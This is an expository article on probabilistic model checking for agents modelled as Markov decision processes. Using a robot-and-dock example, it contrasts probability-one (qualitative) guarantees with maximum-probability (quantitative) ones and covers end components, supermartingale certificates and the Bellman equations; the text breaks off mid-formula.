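# Probability-one guarantees and maximum-probability guarantees for autonomous agents: what each can promise

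## What are the two questions one can ask about an agent that acts under chance?

Probabilistic verification is the branch of computer science that uses proof and exact calculation to work out how reliably a system subject to chance will do what its designers want. Many of these systems are agents, such as robots, controllers and programs that choose their own actions but cannot fully control the results. Qualitative verification determines whether some way of choosing actions meets the designers' requirement with probability one, while quantitative verification finds the highest probability of meeting it that any way of choosing actions can achieve.

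Both questions use the same model, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent picks an action in each state and chance then picks the next state with known probabilities. *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, Größer and Ciesinski, 2009) traces MDPs to Bellman and Howard, who studied them in the 1950s for optimisation problems in operations research. Researchers have since adopted them in robotics, reinforcement learning and the analysis of randomised protocols.

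### A robot, a door and a ramp

An MDP has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, and a finite set of actions. For each state $s$ and each action $a$ available there, it has a probability distribution $\delta(s,a)$ over the next state. The support of that distribution is the set of next states with probability above zero.

A robot in a hall has to reach its charging dock. It can try the door, which often fails to open, or take a ramp that runs past a flight of stairs.

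| State | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| hall | door | dock with probability 0.2, still in the hall with probability 0.8 |
| hall | ramp | dock with probability 0.9, down the stairs with probability 0.1 |
| dock | stay | dock with probability 1 |
| stairs | stay | stairs with probability 1 |

The foot of the stairs is a dead end, a state from which the robot cannot reach the dock whatever it does. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) introduces MDPs with the example of a robot on a six-square grid. When the robot tries to move east from one of the squares, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays where it is. Models used in practice have far more states but the same structure.

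The conclusions below depend on the assumption that the probabilities are determined only by the current state and the action, so the twentieth attempt at the door has the same 0.2 chance as the first. If the door jammed permanently after ten failures, the model would need extra states to count them, and the conclusions would change.

### Policies, runs and their probabilities

A policy, often called a "strategy" or "scheduler" in the literature, is a rule that picks the agent's next action, possibly at random, based on what the agent has seen so far. Formally, it is a function $\sigma$ from finite histories to probability distributions over the actions available in the last state. The policy "always door" needs no memory, but "try the door three times, then take the ramp" requires the agent to count its attempts.

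A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions in which every step has positive probability in the model. By convention, the robot stays at the dock forever once it docks, so runs that stop don't need separate treatment.

A set of runs has a probability only once the policy is fixed, because then only chance determines which run occurs. The probability of a finite history is then the product of the probabilities of its steps. Under "always door", the history hall, hall, dock has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. This is also the probability of the history's cone, the set of all infinite runs that begin with that history. Carathéodory's extension theorem, a standard result of measure theory, extends these probabilities in exactly one way to every set that can be built from cones by complements and countable unions. The notation $\Pr^{\sigma}_{s}(\Phi)$ stands for the probability of the set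 of runs $\Phi$ when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\sigma$.

Under "always door", the robot docks at the first attempt with probability 0.2, at the second with 0.16, at the third with 0.128, and so on. These probabilities sum to 0.2 / (1 − 0.8) = 1. The run on which the door never opens belongs to the cone "still in the hall after $n$ attempts" for every $n$. That cone has probability $0.8^n$, which is about 0.000014 at fifty attempts and approaches zero as $n$ grows. The run's probability is no larger than any of these values, so it is zero. The model still allows the run, since each of its steps has probability 0.8.

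A short argument covers all other policies too. Whatever the robot picks, it leaves the hall with probability at least 0.2 at each step, so it stays there for ever with probability zero. The only other way to miss the dock is to fall down the stairs. A fall requires the ramp, and the robot can take the ramp at most once. Hence, for every policy $\sigma$,

$$\Pr^{\sigma}_{\text{hall}}(\text{reach the dock}) = 1 - 0.1 \times \Pr^{\sigma}_{\text{hall}}(\text{ever take the ramp}).$$

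Taking the ramp at once succeeds with probability 0.9. Trying the door once before taking the ramp raises this to 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92, and trying it up to ten times raises it to about 0.989.

### What counts as success

A specification is the set of runs that count as success. The two basic ones are reachability, "eventually enter a goal state", and safety, "never enter a bad state". For a set $T$ of goal states and a set $B$ of bad states, with $s_k$ for the state at step $k$,

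$$\text{Reach}(T) = \{\text{runs with } s_k \in T \text{ for some } k\}, \qquad \text{Safe}(B) = \{\text{runs with } s_k \notin B \text{ for all } k\}.$$

They are mirror images: a run is safe with respect to the stairs exactly when it fails to reach them.

Richer requirements need a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a run unfolds. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has the operators F ("eventually"), G ("always"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"), which can be nested. G(low → F dock) means that every time the battery runs low, the robot later docks, and G F dock means that it docks infinitely often. Designing a separate algorithm for each formula would be hard, so theorists translate them all into parity objectives. A parity objective labels each state with a whole number, its priority, and a run succeeds if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even.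 For example, "reach the dock" becomes a parity objective if the dock has priority 0 and the other two states have priority 1, because a run that docks then repeats 0 forever and succeeds, while any other run repeats only 1 and fails. Chatterjee and Henzinger explain in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games* that the translation works for every ω-regular specification, a class that includes all of LTL. The translation produces a larger model, which pairs each state of the MDP with a state of an automaton that tracks the run's progress through the specification.

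### Grades of success

A policy meets a specification *surely* if every run that is possible under it succeeds, including runs of probability zero. No policy brings the robot to the dock surely, because a fall is possible if the policy ever takes the ramp with positive probability, and otherwise a run on which the door stays shut is possible. Chatterjee and Henzinger's survey treats sure success as a game in which an adversary replaces chance and may choose any outcome in the support, however unlikely. This standard is harsh for anything that works by retrying, because the adversary can make every retry fail.

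*Almost surely* means with probability one under a single fixed policy. "Always door" reaches the dock almost surely but not surely, because the one run that never reaches it has probability zero. By the formula above, it is also the only policy that succeeds almost surely from the hall, since any chance of ever taking the ramp lowers the probability of success by a tenth of that chance.

The next grade down, *limit-surely*, means with probability as close to one as desired, though each degree of closeness may need a different policy. The contrast with "almost surely" is a matter of which choice comes first:

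$$\text{almost surely: } \exists \sigma\ \forall \varepsilon > 0 \quad \Pr^{\sigma}_{s}(\Phi) \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

$$\text{limit-surely: } \forall \varepsilon > 0\ \exists \sigma \quad \Pr^{\sigma}_{s}(\Phi) \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

Suppose the building's manager requires the robot to give up on the door after some fixed number of tries and take the ramp. With $k$ tries it succeeds with probability $1 - 0.1 \times 0.8^k$. Twenty-one tries are enough for 0.999 and thirty-one for 0.9999, but no finite number gives 1. Under this restriction, the robot can succeed limit-surely but not almost surely. If all policies are allowed, "always door" succeeds almost surely. de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, note that the two grades never differ for reachability in finite MDPs, although they can differ in harder settings, such as games with simultaneous moves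 or agents that cannot see their full situation.

The grades below these allow a real chance of failure. One requires a policy to meet the specification with probability at least $\lambda$, for some threshold $\lambda$ below one. Taking the ramp at once satisfies this for $\lambda = 0.85$ but not for $\lambda = 0.95$. The other requires only that the policy meet the specification with positive probability, which every policy does from the hall and none does from the foot of the stairs.

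For safety, "surely" and "almost surely" are equivalent. If a possible run enters a bad state, it does so after finitely many steps, and the history up to that point has positive probability. So a policy that avoids the stairs with probability one avoids them on every possible run. "Always door" avoids the stairs surely but reaches the dock only almost surely, so a designer who reads "probability one" on a certificate has good reason to check which type of specification it refers to.

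### The two questions, stated exactly

The value of a specification $\Phi$ from state $s$ is the least upper bound, over all policies, of the probability of meeting it:

$$\text{Val}_s(\Phi) = \sup_{\sigma} \Pr^{\sigma}_{s}(\Phi).$$

Qualitative analysis means deciding whether the agent can meet $\Phi$ almost surely, that is, whether some $\sigma$ has $\Pr^{\sigma}_{s}(\Phi) = 1$. In the limit-sure version, one decides whether $\text{Val}_s(\Phi) = 1$. Quantitative analysis means computing or approximating $\text{Val}_s(\Phi)$, or comparing it with a threshold below one.

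The definition needs a supremum because a set of probabilities may have no largest member, as the manager's restricted family shows. For finite MDPs with parity objectives, a maximum would suffice, since Chatterjee and Henzinger report that there is always a policy that attains the value without memory or randomisation.

In such models, an exact value would also settle the qualitative question, because the value is one precisely when some policy succeeds almost surely. People still treat the questions separately because the qualitative answer depends only on the graph of possible transitions, while the value also depends on their probabilities. If the door's chance of opening on each attempt fell from 0.2 to one in a million, the robot could still reach the dock almost surely. But *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) notes that any non-zero probability,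 however small, can break an almost-sure guarantee. Suppose each attempt at the door kept its 0.2 chance of success but also carried a one-in-a-billion risk of a fall down the stairs. The qualitative answer would change to no, while the value would drop by only about five in a billion. Either answer could be the more useful one, depending on what the robot is for.

### Writing the questions as queries

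Verification tools take specifications in a probabilistic temporal logic, the best known of which is PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). Its central operator has the form $P_{\bowtie p}[\psi]$, where $\psi$ describes a set of runs, $p$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $\bowtie$ is one of $<, \leq, \geq, >$. The formula is true in a state if the probability of $\psi$ from that state satisfies the bound. Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, call the formulas with $p$ equal to 0 or 1 the qualitative fragment. They note that $P_{\geq 1}[\psi]$ is weaker than the classical statement that $\psi$ holds on all runs, which is again the difference between "almost surely" and "surely".

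In an MDP the probability depends on the policy, so a formula of this type is incomplete until one decides who controls the choices. Under the *verification* reading, the formula must hold for every policy, which suits a system whose open choices belong to an unpredictable environment. Under the *synthesis* reading, it must hold for at least one policy, which is natural when the choices are the agent's own. The model checker PRISM also accepts numerical queries, $P_{\max=?}[\psi]$ and $P_{\min=?}[\psi]$, which return the highest and lowest probability over all policies.

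| Question about the robot in the hall | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can it reach the dock almost surely? | $P_{\geq 1}[\text{F dock}]$, synthesis | yes, with "always door" |
| Can it reach the dock with probability at least 0.95? | $P_{\geq 0.95}[\text{F dock}]$, synthesis | yes, for instance with four tries at the door and then the ramp |
| What is the value? | $P_{\max=?}[\text{F dock}]$ | 1 |
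| Does it reach the dock almost surely whatever it does? | $P_{\geq 1}[\text{F dock}]$, verification | no, the ramp may fail |
| What is the worst it can do? | $P_{\min=?}[\text{F dock}]$ | 0.9, with the ramp at once |
| What is the best chance of docking without first touching the stairs? | $P_{\max=?}[\neg\text{stairs U dock}]$ | 1 |

The same formula, $P_{\geq 1}[\text{F dock}]$, holds under one reading and fails under the other. The numerical versions are easy to convert, because the lowest probability of success is one minus the highest probability of failure, here 1 − 0.1. Converting the probability-one versions takes more care. "Every policy succeeds almost surely" is the negation of "some policy fails with positive probability", so a procedure that verifies a program against all schedulers does not directly determine whether an agent has a policy that succeeds almost surely.

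### Where the questions came from

In verification, the probability-one question is the older of the two, and it was first asked about adversarial settings. Computer scientists had found that coin tossing lets distributed programs solve coordination problems that no deterministic program can solve, and they needed a notion of correctness for such programs. "Correct on every run" was too strict, for the reason the dock example shows. *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs* (1983) addressed the basic case of whether a program that tosses coins halts. Vardi (1985), in *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs*, considered temporal-logic specifications in general. His model, the concurrent Markov chain, is essentially an MDP in which chance picks the next step in some states and a scheduler picks it in others. A program was correct if it met its specification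 with probability one under every scheduler. Vardi also showed that every set of runs definable by a temporal-logic formula has a well-defined probability, without which neither question would make sense for such specifications.

Vardi's general procedure took time triply exponential in the length of the specification. In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (1995), Courcoubetis and Yannakakis reduced this to time doubly exponential in the length of the specification and quadratic in the size of the program. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid the double exponential in general, though this is less of a problem than it sounds because specifications tend to be short and programs long. For programs without a scheduler, where every choice is random, they also computed the exact probability of meeting the specification.

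The same two authors had by then turned to optimisation. *Markov Decision Processes and Regular Events* (1990) and its 1998 journal version concern an agent whose reward depends on which ω-regular specifications its run satisfies. The journal version investigates when optimal policies exist and gives algorithms that construct them. By 1995, PCTL and a more expressive related logic could already express numerical bounds on probabilities as formulas. *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems* (Bianco and de Alfaro, 1995) addressed model checking for these logics on systems that combine probability with nondeterministic choice. Kwiatkowska and Parker's tutorial dates the first industrial-strength probabilistic model checkers to the 2000s.

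## How is it proved that a policy succeeds with probability one?

The robot that keeps trying the door eventually docks with probability one because each attempt has the same nonzero chance of success, however many have failed before. Proofs for larger finite models use the same idea, except that one "attempt" may take many steps.

### The lemma behind the proofs

Fix a policy that needs no memory. Suppose there are a number of steps $n$ and a probability $q > 0$ such that, from every state the run can be in before it reaches the goal, it reaches the goal within the next $n$ steps with probability at least $q$. Then, for every $k$,

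$$\Pr(\text{the run misses the goal for } kn \text{ steps}) \leq (1-q)^k.$$

To prove this, we divide the run into blocks of $n$ steps. A run that misses the goal for $kn$ steps misses it in each of the first $k$ blocks. It misses in the first block with probability at most $1-q$. If it misses, the second block starts in a state that still satisfies the assumption, so it misses again with probability at most $1-q$. The same holds for each later block, so the probability of missing in all $k$ blocks is at most $(1-q)^k$. This bound tends to zero as $k$ grows. A run that never reaches the goal misses it for $kn$ steps for every $k$, so the probability of never reaching the goal is zero. For "always door", $n = 1$ and $q = 0.2$, so the bound is $0.8^k$.

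In a finite model, suitable $n$ and $q$ exist whenever every state the policy can reach has a path to the goal, so nobody has to calculate them. The shortest such path visits no state twice, so in a model with $N$ states it has fewer than $N$ steps. If $c$ is the smallest positive probability of any single step under the policy, the path has probability at least $c^N$, and the lemma applies with $n = N$ and $q = c^N$. Conversely, if the policy can reach a state with no path to the goal, it gets there with positive probability and then fails. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, state both directions in one proposition, which says that a memoryless policy succeeds almost surely exactly when it allows a path to the goal from each state it can reach.

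The lemma can greatly overestimate how long success takes. If a robot must open ten doors in a row, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, it needs 50 attempts on average. But the lemma, with $n = 10$ and $q = 0.2^{10}$, guarantees a chance of failure below one half only after about 68 million steps. This doesn't matter for a proof of probability one, because any positive $q$ is enough.

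### Finding the winning region

The proposition applies to one policy at a time. A model with thirty states and two actions in each has more than a billion memoryless policies, so checking them all is impractical. A short algorithm finds the winning region, the set of all states from which some policy succeeds with probability one, without checking each policy. It treats goal states as final, so a run that enters one stays there.

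1. Search backwards from the goal along the remaining actions, and delete every state that the search does not find. These states can no longer reach the goal.
2. Delete every action that has a deleted state in its support.
3. If step 1 or step 2 deleted anything, return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

In the dock example, the backward search finds the dock and the hall but not the foot of the stairs, so step 1 deletes that state. Step 2 deletes "ramp", because the foot of the stairs is in its support, and keeps "door", which leads only to the dock or back to the hall. In the second round the hall still reaches the dock through the door, so nothing changes and the algorithm stops with the hall and the dock as the winning region.

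The repetition matters when one deletion causes another. Without the door in the model, the first round would again delete the stairs and then "ramp". The hall would then have no actions left, so the second round would delete it too, leaving only the dock.

No deletion removes a policy that succeeds almost surely. Every policy is certain to fail from a state deleted in the first round. An action that may lead to such a state has a positive probability of failure, so a policy that succeeds almost surely can never use it. Once those actions are gone, no policy can succeed almost surely from a state that has no path to the goal, and the same reasoning covers each later round. Conversely, every surviving state has a path to the goal, and no surviving action leads out of the surviving set. By the lemma, a policy that makes progress along those paths therefore reaches the goal with probability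 one.

That proviso is necessary. If the robot could also wait in the hall, waiting would survive as an action because it leads to no deleted state, but a robot that always waits never docks. The backward search finds states in order of their distance from the goal, so it can be used to identify actions that make progress. A policy that always picks an action with some chance of reducing that distance succeeds almost surely. So does a policy that picks at random among all surviving actions, since it sometimes picks such actions several times in a row.

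Baier and colleagues write the algorithm as two nested loops. The outer loop keeps a set $R$ of candidate states, which at first contains every state. The inner loop starts from the goal and adds each state that has an action whose possible next states all lie in $R$ and include at least one state already added. The states collected this way become the new $R$, and the procedure ends when $R$ stops shrinking.

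Both versions use only the support of each action, not its exact probabilities. This is enough because, by the lemma, changing the probabilities without changing the support changes $q$ but cannot make it zero.

With $N$ states and $m$ possible transitions, one backward search takes time proportional to $m$. Each round except the last deletes at least one state, so the whole computation takes at most order $N \cdot m$ time. *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives* (Chatterjee, Joglekar and colleagues, 2011) gives the same bound for the classical algorithm for a harder task, visiting the goal infinitely often (a Büchi objective), and presents another algorithm that takes order $m\sqrt{m}$ time. For a model with a million states and ten million transitions, the second bound is about 300 times smaller.

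Researchers in AI planning arrived at the same problem from another direction. A *strong* plan must reach the goal surely, while a *strong cyclic* plan, such as "always door", may loop as long as the goal stays reachable. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies note that strong cyclic planning is equivalent to the qualitative analysis of reachability, so an algorithm for one also solves the other. Majumdar, Mallik and Soudjani (2020), in *Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Büchi Specifications on Stochastic Systems*, use a third description, which goes back to the 1980s. In a finite model, one can replace chance with a fair adversary, which must pick each possible outcome infinitely often if it faces the same choice infinitely often, so it cannot hold the door shut forever.

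### From reaching a goal to temporal logic

A specification such as "every time the battery runs low, the robot later docks" concerns the whole infinite run, and the robot's current position alone does not determine whether it still has to dock. An automaton with two states, "nothing pending" and "docking pending", keeps track of this. A low battery moves the automaton to the second state, and a visit to the dock moves it back to the first. In the product of the MDP and the automaton, "hall, docking pending" and "hall, nothing pending" are different states, but the actions keep their probabilities. The specification becomes a parity objective when states with nothing pending have priority 0 and the others have priority 1. A run then fails exactly when docking becomes pending and stays pending forever.

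The remaining step is to determine which priorities can recur forever, which requires end components. An end component consists of a set of states $T$ and a non-empty set of permitted actions for each state in $T$. The permitted actions must never lead out of $T$, and they must connect every state in $T$ to every other.

Suppose the robot also has an action "leave" that takes it from the dock back to the hall with probability 1. The hall and the dock, with the actions "door" and "leave", now form an end component, in which the robot can go back and forth indefinitely. The dock alone, with the action "stay", is another end component, and so is the foot of the stairs. The hall alone is not, because every action there may take the robot elsewhere. No end component contains "ramp", because the robot cannot return from the foot of the stairs.

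Two facts make end components useful, and both follow from the reasoning behind the lemma. The first is that an agent inside an end component can visit all of its states infinitely often with probability one, for example by picking at random among the permitted actions. The second is that, under any policy, the states and actions that recur infinitely often form an end component with probability one. This result is de Alfaro's, and Baier and colleagues base their method on it. If an agent takes an action infinitely often from the same state, each possible outcome of that action almost surely occurs infinitely often too. The recurring states therefore include every state the recurring actions can lead to.

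An end component of the product is called accepting if the smallest priority in it is even. An agent that reaches an accepting end component can stay there and visit every state in it infinitely often, which meets the specification almost surely. An agent that never reaches one fails almost surely. This reduces the specification to a reachability problem whose goal is the union of the accepting end components, and the deletion algorithm solves it.

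A model can have exponentially many end components, but it is enough to find the maximal ones, which are not contained in any larger end component. These do not overlap, so there are at most as many of them as there are states. An algorithm finds them by splitting the graph into its strongly connected parts, deleting the actions that may leave their part, and repeating until nothing changes. For a parity objective, the algorithm runs once for each even priority $d$, after removing all states with priorities below $d$, and keeps the components that contain a state of priority $d$. These steps again use only the graph.

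The main computational difficulty is the size of the automaton. The product requires a deterministic automaton, since otherwise it is unclear which automaton state a transition should lead to, and a deterministic automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A more recent alternative is an automaton that is "good for MDPs", which leaves some choices open but lets the agent make them during the run without lowering its best probability of success. According to *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026), qualitative analysis takes time polynomial in the sizes of the model and the automaton if the automaton is good for MDPs, but time exponential in the size of the automaton if it is an arbitrary nondeterministic one.

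### Where the graph is no longer enough

All these arguments need a single $q$ that works for every state. A finite model always has one, but an infinite model may not.

Consider a random walk on the integers 0, 1, 2, and so on, with the goal at 0. At each step the walk moves one place away from the goal with probability $p$ and one place closer with probability $1-p$. Let $h$ be the probability that the walk ever gets one place closer than it is now. Either the first step achieves this, or the first step goes the wrong way and the walk has to gain two places, so

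$$h = (1-p) + p\,h^2.$$

The solutions are $1$ and $(1-p)/p$. The smaller one is correct, because the probability of gaining a place within $k$ steps starts at zero, grows with $k$, and never exceeds the smaller solution. For $p \leq 0.5$, $h = 1$, so the walk reaches the goal almost surely from any distance. For $p > 0.5$, $h = (1-p)/p$, and the walk reaches the goal from distance $d$ with probability $h^d$. With $p = 0.51$, this probability is $(0.49/0.51)^{10}$, or about 0.67, from distance 10 and about 0.02 from distance 100.

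The graph is the same in all these cases. Every state has a path to the goal, so the deletion algorithm, if it could run on an infinite graph, would delete nothing and return "yes" for $p = 0.51$ as well. The lemma fails here because a walk at distance $d$ needs at least $d$ steps to reach the goal, so no fixed $n$ is large enough for every distance. When $p$ is above one half, the walk also tends to drift farther and farther from the goal.

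For some infinite models, graph analysis settles the probability-one question just as it does for finite ones. This is true of decisive Markov chains, a notion that *Taming denumerable Markov decision processes with decisiveness* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2020) builds on. A Markov chain is an MDP without choices, and it is decisive if almost every run either reaches the target or enters a state from which the target is unreachable. The walk is decisive for $p \leq 0.5$ but not for larger $p$, where, with positive probability, a run never reaches the goal even though the goal always remains reachable.

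The almost-sure and limit-sure questions can also differ in infinite models. Bertrand and colleagues consider processes that exchange messages over unreliable channels, and add a gamble that fails with probability $2^{-w}$ when the channels hold $w$ messages. An agent can make its chance of success as close to one as it likes only if the channels can fill up without bound, because it can then wait for a large $w$ before gambling. Each gamble may still fail. No algorithm can decide in general whether such channels have a bound, so none can decide whether the value of these models is one. However, an algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches a target almost surely in the same type of system.

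Continuous models, in which a state may consist of a position and a speed, have similar problems. Majumdar and colleagues give an example with a Büchi objective in which no state wins almost surely but the highest probability of success is above zero. This cannot happen in a finite model, because a successful run must end in an accepting end component, whose states all belong to the winning region.

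### Certificates for infinite models

If the graph does not settle the question, one can look for a certificate, a function on the states whose existence proves the claim. The basic certificate for almost-sure reachability is a ranking supermartingale. It is a function $V$ that is never negative and that falls by at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ in expectation at every step before the goal:

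$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(\text{next state}) \mid s\right] \leq V(s) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ outside the goal that the policy can reach}.$$

Each step lowers $V$ by at least $\varepsilon$ on average, and $V$ cannot go below zero, so the expected number of steps to the goal is at most $V(s)/\varepsilon$. If that expectation is finite, the run reaches the goal with probability one. For "always door", set $V(\text{hall}) = 5$ and $V(\text{dock}) = 0$. The expected value of $V$ after one attempt is 0.8 × 5 = 4, so $\varepsilon = 1$ and the bound is five attempts, which is exactly the expected number. A policy that may take the ramp has no such certificate, because a robot at the foot of the stairs stays there and $V$ cannot fall.

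For the random walk, $V$ can be the distance to the goal, which changes by $2p - 1$ per step on average. With $p = 0.49$ it falls by 0.02, which proves almost-sure success and bounds the expected time from distance 10 by 500 steps. Unlike the graph method, this calculation uses the probabilities, and it correctly fails with $p = 0.51$, where the walk may never reach the goal. It also fails at exactly $p = 0.5$, although the walk does reach the goal almost surely. No other choice of $V$ would help, because a ranking supermartingale implies that the expected time to the goal is finite, and at $p = 0.5$ it is infinite.

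A pair of functions closes this gap. *On Certificates for Almost Sure Reachability in Stochastic Systems* (Bahari Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses a theorem that applies to a broad class of systems with continuous states. The theorem requires a *drift* function, which grows without limit far from the origin and does not rise in expectation outside some bounded region, and a *variant* function, which is positive outside the target. Wherever the drift function is below a given level, the variant must fall by at least a fixed amount with at least a fixed probability. The drift function keeps runs from escaping to infinity, and the variant provides the fixed chance of progress that the lemma needs within each bounded region. Such a pair exists exactly when the system reaches the target almost surely from every starting point. In the balanced walk, distance can serve as both functions,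 because it does not change on average and falls by one with probability one half.

The theorem guarantees that the functions exist but does not say how to find them. Software usually searches a fixed family, such as quadratic functions or polynomials. Bahari Kordabad, Majumdar and Soudjani (2025), in *Sum-of-Squares Certificates for Almost-Sure Reachability of Stochastic Polynomial Systems*, turn the search for the pair into an optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle, and certify two example systems. But the family may not contain a certificate even when one exists, so a failed search proves nothing about the system. *On Certificates* gives the example of a walk on the real line whose steps are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The function $|x|$ certifies that the walk comes within distance 2 of the origin almost surely. No quadratic function does, because the expected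 value of $x^2$ rises by one third at every step. The paper also constructs a system with polynomial dynamics that has a certificate containing a logarithm but no polynomial certificate.

### Neural controllers, and certificates for a probability below one

A neural network is a much more flexible family than the quadratics, and many controllers are neural networks themselves. Most of the work on neural certificates aims at a threshold below one, for which it uses a close relative of the ranking supermartingale. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, verify that a controller reaches a target without first entering an unsafe region, with probability at least $\lambda$. Their starting point is the reach-avoid supermartingale, a non-negative function $V$ that satisfies three conditions:

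- $V \leq 1$ in every starting state;
- $V \geq 1/(1-\lambda)$ in every unsafe state;
- outside the target, as long as $V$ is below $1/(1-\lambda)$, it falls by at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ per step in expectation.

A run can enter the unsafe region only if $V$ rises from at most 1 to at least $1/(1-\lambda)$. Because $V$ is non-negative and never rises in expectation, this happens with probability at most $1-\lambda$, just as a gambler in a fair game has at most a one-in-ten chance of multiplying a stake by ten. $V$ also falls steadily in expectation, so the probability that a run continues forever without reaching either region is zero.

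For the robot that takes the ramp at once, $V$ can be 1 in the hall, 0 at the dock and 9.1 at the foot of the stairs. Its expected value one step after the hall is 0.91, so $V$ falls in expectation. Since 9.1 is just above 1/(1 − 0.89), this proves that the robot succeeds with probability at least 0.89. Similar choices of $V$ prove every threshold below the true probability of 0.9.

Badings and colleagues obtain the certificate with two programs that alternate. A learner trains a network to satisfy the three conditions and adjusts the controller as it does so. A verifier then checks the conditions on a grid of points and uses a bound on how steeply the functions can change to extend the check to the points in between. Where a condition fails, the verifier either refines the grid or returns the point to the learner as a counterexample. The resulting proof applies to the modelled system and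 doesn't depend on the training being reliable.

High thresholds make this difficult because they require a steep function, which needs a very fine grid. For $\lambda = 0.999999$, the function has to rise from 1 in the starting states to a million in the unsafe ones. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of $V$, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. In one worked example with $\lambda = 0.9999$, this allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension, or over 3,600 times fewer cells in two dimensions. With this change and tighter bounds on steepness, they verified thresholds as high as 99.9999%. The method cannot reach 100%, since $1/(1-\lambda)$ is then infinite. A proof of probability one has to show instead that the run can never enter the unsafe region, and then use a ranking argument for reaching the target.

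*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to systems that move in continuous time and must reach one region, avoid another and then stay where they are. One of its examples is a neural controller for an inverted pendulum subject to random disturbances.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) gives probability-one certificates called Streett supermartingales. They prove statements of the form "if the run visits $A$ infinitely often, it also visits $B$ infinitely often", which can be combined to express any LTL formula. A certificate for one such statement is a function that must fall in expectation in the states of $A$ outside $B$, must not rise in expectation outside both sets, and may jump up in $B$. The paper also proves that reinforcement learning, the standard method for training agents by reward,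 already calculates such a function. A "value function" gives the total reward that a policy can expect from each state, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. With a suitable reward, the largest possible total minus this function is a certificate.

In the dock example, suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends at the dock, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Under "always door", the expected discounted total is 10 starting from the dock and about 6.43 starting from the hall. Subtracting these from the maximum of 10 gives 0 for the dock and about 3.57 for the hall. After one attempt at the door from the hall, the expected difference falls from 3.57 to about 2.86, as required.

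The theorem assumes that the policy succeeds almost surely and that the expected time to the next reward has a uniform bound. In practice, one would therefore train a policy, take its value function as a candidate and check the conditions. The theorem holds for infinite and continuous state spaces, but Abate and colleagues tested it only on a finite grid world, where they solved the value function's equations exactly. A value function learned from samples has errors, and it is not yet known how often such a function passes the check on a large continuous system.

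### Why ask only for a yes or a no?

Researchers have offered two main reasons for asking only the qualitative question. First, Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies argue that success with probability one is the strongest guarantee probability theory can express. Some applications need that guarantee. For example, if a scheduler tosses coins to share a processor among several threads, its designer wants every thread to make progress with probability one, and would not accept a fixed chance that some thread waits forever.

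The other reason is that a threshold below one is hard to justify. Chatterjee, Joglekar and colleagues argue that because a model simplifies the real system, the right threshold is difficult to choose even where some risk of failure is acceptable. If the door's 0.2 is a rough estimate, there is little reason to require 0.95 rather than 0.94. They add that analysts of randomised distributed algorithms commonly require probability one.

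This second argument counts only against setting a pass mark, not against calculating the probability and letting people judge it. The qualitative question also leaves designers with difficult choices, because someone has to decide which outcomes are impossible, and counting a single one-in-a-billion fall as possible can reverse the answer. Thresholds are useful to designers too. For a protocol that lets processes take turns with a shared resource, Baier and colleagues list two typical requirements: every waiting process almost surely gets its turn, and it has at least a 99% chance of doing so after asking five times. An engineer who wants the number usually needs the qualitative answer first anyway. Chatterjee, Joglekar and colleagues reported in 2011 that, for parity objectives, every algorithm in practical use began with the qualitative analysis and then calculated probabilities from its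 result.

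## How is the best achievable probability computed, and can the number be trusted?

Graph analysis finds the states whose value is one, and a backward search from the goal finds those whose value is zero. The remaining states need a calculation, which starts from the fact that an agent's best chance of success from a state is the chance its best action gives it, averaged over the states that action may lead to.

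### The optimality equations and the linear program

Let $x_s$ be the value of state $s$ for reaching a set $T$ of goal states. Then

$$x_s = 1 \ \text{ for } s \in T, \qquad x_s = \max_{a} \sum_{t} \delta(s,a)(t)\, x_t \ \text{ for } s \notin T.$$

These are the optimality equations, also known as the Bellman equations. The foot of the stairs has value 0, so the equation for the hall is

$$x_{\text{hall}} = \max(0.2 + 0.8\,x_{\text{hall}},\ 0.9).$$

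The door's term is $0.2 + 0.8\,x_{\text{hall}}$, because a failed attempt leaves the robot where it was, and the ramp's term is 0.9. The door's term exceeds $x_{\text{hall}}$ whenever $x_{\text{hall}}$ is below 1, so 1 is the only solution.

Some of these equations have many solutions. At the foot of the stairs the robot can only stay, so the equation there is $x_{\text{stairs}} = x_{\text{stairs}}$, which any number satisfies. The best achievable probabilities are the least solution with all numbers between 0 and 1. A larger solution includes some probability of success that doesn't come from any path to the goal.

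Baier and colleagues find the least solution with a linear program, which minimises a sum under linear inequalities:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_s x_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_s \geq \sum_t \delta(s,a)(t)\,x_t \ \text{ for all } s \notin T \text{ and all actions } a,$$

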